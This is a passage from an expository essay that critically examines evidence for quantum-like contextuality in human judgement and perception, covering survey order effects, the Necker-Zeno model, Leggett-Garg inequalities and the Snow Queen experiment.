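where every change counts as positive. The QQ equality makes the left side zero. Data that satisfy it therefore have no residual contextuality, however much the rates move. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the left side is 0.3 percentage points and the right side is 5.3 + 9.5 = 14.8. The baseball poll also passes, although it violates the equality, because the share with different answers changed by 15 points and the two rates by 12 points each.

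In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) applied the rule to 73 pairs of survey questions, nearly all of them from the surveys that had supported the QQ equality. In 67 pairs, the changes in rates were more than large enough to rule out contextuality. Five of the other six pairs were consistent with the equality, and the last deviated from it with a p-value of 0.008. With 73 tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.01 about half the time. The surveys therefore don't show this kind of contextuality because their results fit the QQ equality, which is the main success of the quantum-like models.

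The two-group design can't show contextuality either. Its groups have only question A in common, and the data always fit an account in which no more people change their answer to A than the difference between the groups requires. Dzhafarov and Kujala find no contextuality even in the double-slit experiment, the original model for interference in answers, if each variable records whether the particle went through a given slit and hit the detector. The result depends on that choice of variables, and with three slits the analysis may or may not find contextuality.

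A positive result wouldn't rule out ordinary influence between answers, because the criterion subtracts only the influence that shows up in the rates of yes answers. Suppose half of all people say yes to each question in both orders, but everyone gives the same answer to both questions when A comes first and different answers when B comes first. The share giving different answers then goes from 0 to 100%, which produces the largest residual contextuality possible. The three-state machine can do this by repeating its last answer when asked B and giving the opposite one when asked A.

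### The Necker cube and three time scales

Some tests use the spontaneous changes in what a viewer sees in an ambiguous figure. Atmanspacher, Filk and Römer, in *Complementarity in Bistable Perception*, base their "Necker-Zeno" model of these changes on the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent observation slows the changes of a quantum system. They borrow the mathematics without claiming that a quantum process causes the changes in perception.

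In the model, the two readings of the cube are two axes. Between observations the state turns away from its axis, and the chance of a changed reading after a short time t is about (t/t₀)², where t₀ is a constant. The viewer's mind updates its reading at intervals of ΔT, and each update puts the state back on one of the axes. Each interval therefore carries a chance of (ΔT/t₀)² of a change. Dividing ΔT by this chance gives the average time T between changes, t₀²/ΔT, or

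T × ΔT = t₀²

Atmanspacher and colleagues take ΔT to be the shortest gap at which people can tell which of two stimuli came first, 25 to 70 milliseconds. They set t₀ at about 300 milliseconds because a brain response occurs about that long after a stimulus. With a ΔT of 30 milliseconds, T is 3 seconds, the usual time between changes. But the full range of ΔT gives values of T from 1.3 to 3.6 seconds, so the agreement is only rough.

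A 2007 experiment by Kornmeier and colleagues provides a better test. They showed the cube intermittently and varied the length of the blanks. Atmanspacher and colleagues used the blank as t₀ and fitted only ΔT, at about 70 milliseconds. The model predicts 3.6 seconds between changes for blanks of half a second and about 14 seconds for blanks of one second, and they report a good match with the data. *Mind and Matter*, a summary by Atmanspacher's institute in Freiburg (IGPP), also describes a 2017 study in which viewers with a slower brain response to the cube saw fewer changes, as the model predicts.

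The model fit the spread of these times less well. It predicted that the shortest times would be the most common, but one change rarely follows straight after another. A refined version lets the speed of turning or the update interval vary at first, which Atmanspacher and colleagues interpret as heightened attention. They introduced this variation to match the observed spread, so the improved fit is weak evidence for the refined version.

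The relation between the time scales doesn't require a superposition. A classical process gives the same relation, with a different meaning for t₀, if a reading changes only after two chance events in succession and each update resets the count. For short times, the chance that both events have happened also grows with the square of the time. The data on blanks therefore support the squared law but don't show which kind of process produces it.

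### Bell inequalities in time

In 2010 Atmanspacher and Filk proposed a test that could separate the two. Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, describe it. Viewers report their reading of an ambiguous figure at two of three moments, with a separate condition for each pair of moments. Let p₁₂ be the chance that the readings at moments 1 and 2 differ, and so on. If a viewer always has one definite reading, a difference between moments 1 and 3 must have arisen either between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, so

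p₁₂ + p₂₃ ≥ p₁₃

This is the limit K ≤ 1 from the experiment with cups, written in terms of changes. It is a "temporal Bell inequality", which the physicists Anthony Leggett and Anupam Garg introduced in 1985 for one system measured at several times.

The Necker-Zeno model can violate the inequality. Suppose the state turns by 30 degrees between successive moments while nobody observes it. The chance of a change is the squared sine of the angle, which is 0.25 for each short gap and 0.75 for the long gap from the first moment to the third. The long gap's 0.75 is more than the two short gaps' total of 0.5. With a t₀ of 300 milliseconds, the moments would be 157 milliseconds apart.

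Atmanspacher and colleagues earlier suggested using four moments, at 0, 236, 471 and 707 milliseconds. These times appear to be twice as long as they should be. Under the model's formula, all four correlations are zero for the gaps between these times, and the largest violation comes at 0, 118, 236 and 353 milliseconds.

The inequality also assumes that a viewer's report at one moment doesn't affect what she sees at the next. Atmanspacher and colleagues call this an important caveat and suggest measuring the influence to check that it is smaller than the violation. Ordinary perceptual memory is one such influence, because what people see when an ambiguous display returns depends partly on what they saw before it disappeared and how long it was gone. If the display appeared only at the two tested moments, the blank would be longest between moments 1 and 3, so memory could affect p₁₃ differently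 from p₁₂ and p₂₃. If memory made p₁₃ larger than their sum, the inequality would fail without any superposition.

Tsuchiya and colleagues say the search for violations is still at a very early stage. They point to promising results by Waddup and colleagues on decisions rather than perception. According to *Leggett–Garg Tests of Collective Excitation–Inhibition Dynamics in Neuronal Circuits* (2026), the evidence from that group's second experiment, on human memory, is "suggestive", and signalling is a central issue for all such tests.

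The 2014 experiment with Schröder's stair applied the same inequality to different tilts of the drawing instead of different moments. *Violation of contextual generalization of the Leggett-Garg inequality* reports a maximum K of 1.25, at tilts of 0, 10 and 20 degrees. That value combines answers from all three groups, who saw the tilts in random, increasing or decreasing order. K never exceeded 1 within a single group. The reported margin of ±0.213 at 80% confidence comes from a cautious method and corresponds to a standard error of about 0.095, so 1.25 is about 2.6 standard errors above the limit. That would be fairly strong evidence from one planned comparison, but 1.25 was the largest K among the 27 ways to combine the groups for those tilts.

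A larger sample wouldn't remove the main difficulty. Masanari Asano, Khrennikov and their colleagues acknowledge that the rates of each answer changed with the order of the tilts, and that one such change is enough to rule out a joint distribution independent of context. A K above 1 therefore adds little. Dzhafarov and colleagues applied their criterion to the tilts of 40, 45 and 50 degrees, for which K also exceeded 1 in some combinations. The result was −1.233, and only a value above zero indicates residual contextuality. The changes in rates account for the whole effect of tilt order on what people saw.

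### The Snow Queen

For the four-question version of Bell's test, the criterion is

residual = S − 2 − 2 × (sum of the changes in the four yes rates)

Here the minus sign in S goes on whichever term makes S largest. "The Animal Acts" gives −3.36. Dzhafarov and colleagues also examined 23 ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip", which people interpreted after seeing other words, and all 23 results were negative. Their own laboratory experiments, in which a few people adjusted one shape to match another over thousands of trials, also gave negative results. The team suggested that all dependence on context in human behaviour might come from direct influence.

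Two years later, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, reported a counterexample. They reasoned that earlier experiments had failed because the correlations between answers were too weak, and designed one that made S as large as possible. They told 1,799 people online that in Hans Christian Andersen's story Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Snow Queen beautiful and evil, the Troll unattractive and evil, and the old Finn woman unattractive and kind. Each person chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the two choices had to match the story. These are the results for the answers that did:

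| Choice | Rate in one pairing | Rate in the other | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda, not the Troll | 88.7% (with beauty) | 84.1% (with kindness) | 4.6 |
| Snow Queen, not the old Finn woman | 83.7% (with beauty) | 62.6% (with kindness) | 21.1 |
| Beautiful, not unattractive | 88.7% (with Gerda or Troll) | 83.7% (with the other two) | 5.0 |
| Kind, not evil | 84.1% (with Gerda or Troll) | 37.4% (with the other two) | 46.7 |

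The changes add up to 77.4 percentage points, or 0.774. S is at its maximum of 4, so the residual is 4 − 2 − 2 × 0.774 = 0.452, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.226 to 0.668. Including the roughly 8% of answers that didn't match the story lowers the residual to 0.279, and its interval, from 0.008 to 0.506, still excludes zero.

The result is statistically solid, but the instructions produced the large S. A participant who settles all four choices in advance and starts with Gerda must choose "beautiful", because Gerda is beautiful. They must then choose the Snow Queen, the beautiful character in the other pair, and so must also choose "evil". But Gerda is kind, so "evil" doesn't fit her. Whatever the starting choice, everyone who follows the story has to change at least one answer between pairings. The required changes therefore add up to at least 100 points, while the answer rates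 account for only 77.4.

If a coin decided between the two correct pairs in every condition, each rate would be 50%, no rate would change between conditions, and the residual would rise to 2, the largest possible. Cervantes and Dzhafarov point out that this exceeds what either classical or quantum physics allows for separate particles. People can produce such a result because one choice determines the other on the same screen. Busemeyer remarked to them that the respondents need not be people.

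Cervantes and Dzhafarov deny that the design forced their result. If the rates in the table had been 7 points higher or lower in the right places, the residual would have been −0.004. In simulations with randomly chosen rates, about two-thirds of the cases showed no contextuality. Cervantes and Dzhafarov are right, but the result then depends on how strongly people prefer one permitted pair to the other. If people had preferred heroines more consistently, the rates would have changed more and the contextuality would have vanished. It's hard to see why the strength of a preference should reveal anything quantum-like.

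Cervantes and Dzhafarov use "direct influence" as a mathematical term for changes in rates, whatever the psychological mechanism. By this definition, the finding is sound and refutes the conjecture that human behaviour never shows residual contextuality. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) notes that a character and a characteristic might seem too different to pair, then reports more residual contextuality in a follow-up. Making the choices more alike doesn't answer the objection if the instructions still determine which pairs people may choose.

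### Entangled concepts

Aerts and others had earlier argued from Bell violations that human concepts are entangled. Tull and Ozawa examine three of these data sets and report none of their own. Besides "The Animal Acts", they discuss "ring pen", an ambiguous phrase, and an experiment in which people picked two compass directions as the best example of "two different wind directions". All three exceed Bell's limit of 2. Applying Dzhafarov and Kujala's criterion to the published shares gives:

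| Data | S | Twice the changes in rates | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind directions | 2.48 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| The Animal Acts | 2.42 | 3.78 | −3.36 |
| Ring pen | 2.60 | 1.20 | −0.60 |
| Snow Queen, all answers | 3.35 | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Snow Queen, correct answers | 4.00 | 1.55 | 0.45 |

Tull and Ozawa's main objection is that the three data sets violate no-signalling. In the wind experiment, for example, 38% chose north-east over south-west when the other choice was between north and south, and 55% did when it was between east and west. No classical or quantum model with two separate decisions can produce this difference, so Bell's theorem doesn't apply.

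Aerts replies that the rates can change without any signal passing between the choices, and he and his colleagues treat each phrase as one entangled measurement. But Tull and Ozawa point out that a classical model can do the same by treating the pair as a single question with four possible answers and drawing the answers with the observed frequencies.

A convincing test, in their view, would use two decisions that people make separately, with answer rates that don't depend on the accompanying question. S would have to exceed 2, and a quantum model would fit only if S were at most 2.83. Ideally, the order of the decisions would also have no effect. The Snow Queen experiment fails to meet nearly all of these conditions. Its two choices had to match, the rate of choosing "kind" fell by more than half between pairings, and S was above 2.83 even with the incorrect answers included.

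Tull and Ozawa suggest showing people a video and asking one question about the sound, either whether it was loud or whether it was far away, and one about the image, either whether it was red or whether it was natural. They expect no-signalling to be the main obstacle because the parts of a mind are so interconnected.

### Proposed tests on perception

Tsuchiya and colleagues want to apply these tests to qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of a sunset. They suggest that some qualia have no definite value until a person attends to or reports them.

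Data already exist for one of their lines of evidence. In a 2023 experiment by Epping and colleagues, people's ratings of how similar two colours were depended on which colour came first. A quantum-like model that represents each of nine colours as a subspace of a three-dimensional space fitted the ratings better than models that represent colours as points and similarity as distance. This is good evidence against the distance models, but because the result is an order effect, Tull and Ozawa's theorem still guarantees that a classical alternative exists.

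Another proposal is to show an object so briefly or faintly that people are unsure of its colour, shape and position, and to ask each time about only two of the three. If all three are definite and reporting doesn't affect them, then

p(red) − p(red and circle) − p(red and left) + p(circle and left) ≥ 0

Subtracting the red objects on the left and the red circles from all red objects removes the red circles on the left twice. Adding back all circles on the left, red or not, at least makes up for the double subtraction.

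In 2023 Peter Bruza and colleagues reported a violation of an inequality of this kind for judgements of whether a face looked trustworthy, dominant and intelligent. Tsuchiya and colleagues accept that quantum theory isn't the only possible explanation, and that such tests depend on assumptions that are difficult to check. Judging a face as dominant could easily make it look less trustworthy. Colour, shape and position may influence one another less than impressions of character do. The experiment would also partly test for such influence, since the share of people who report red should be the same whether they also report the shape or the position.
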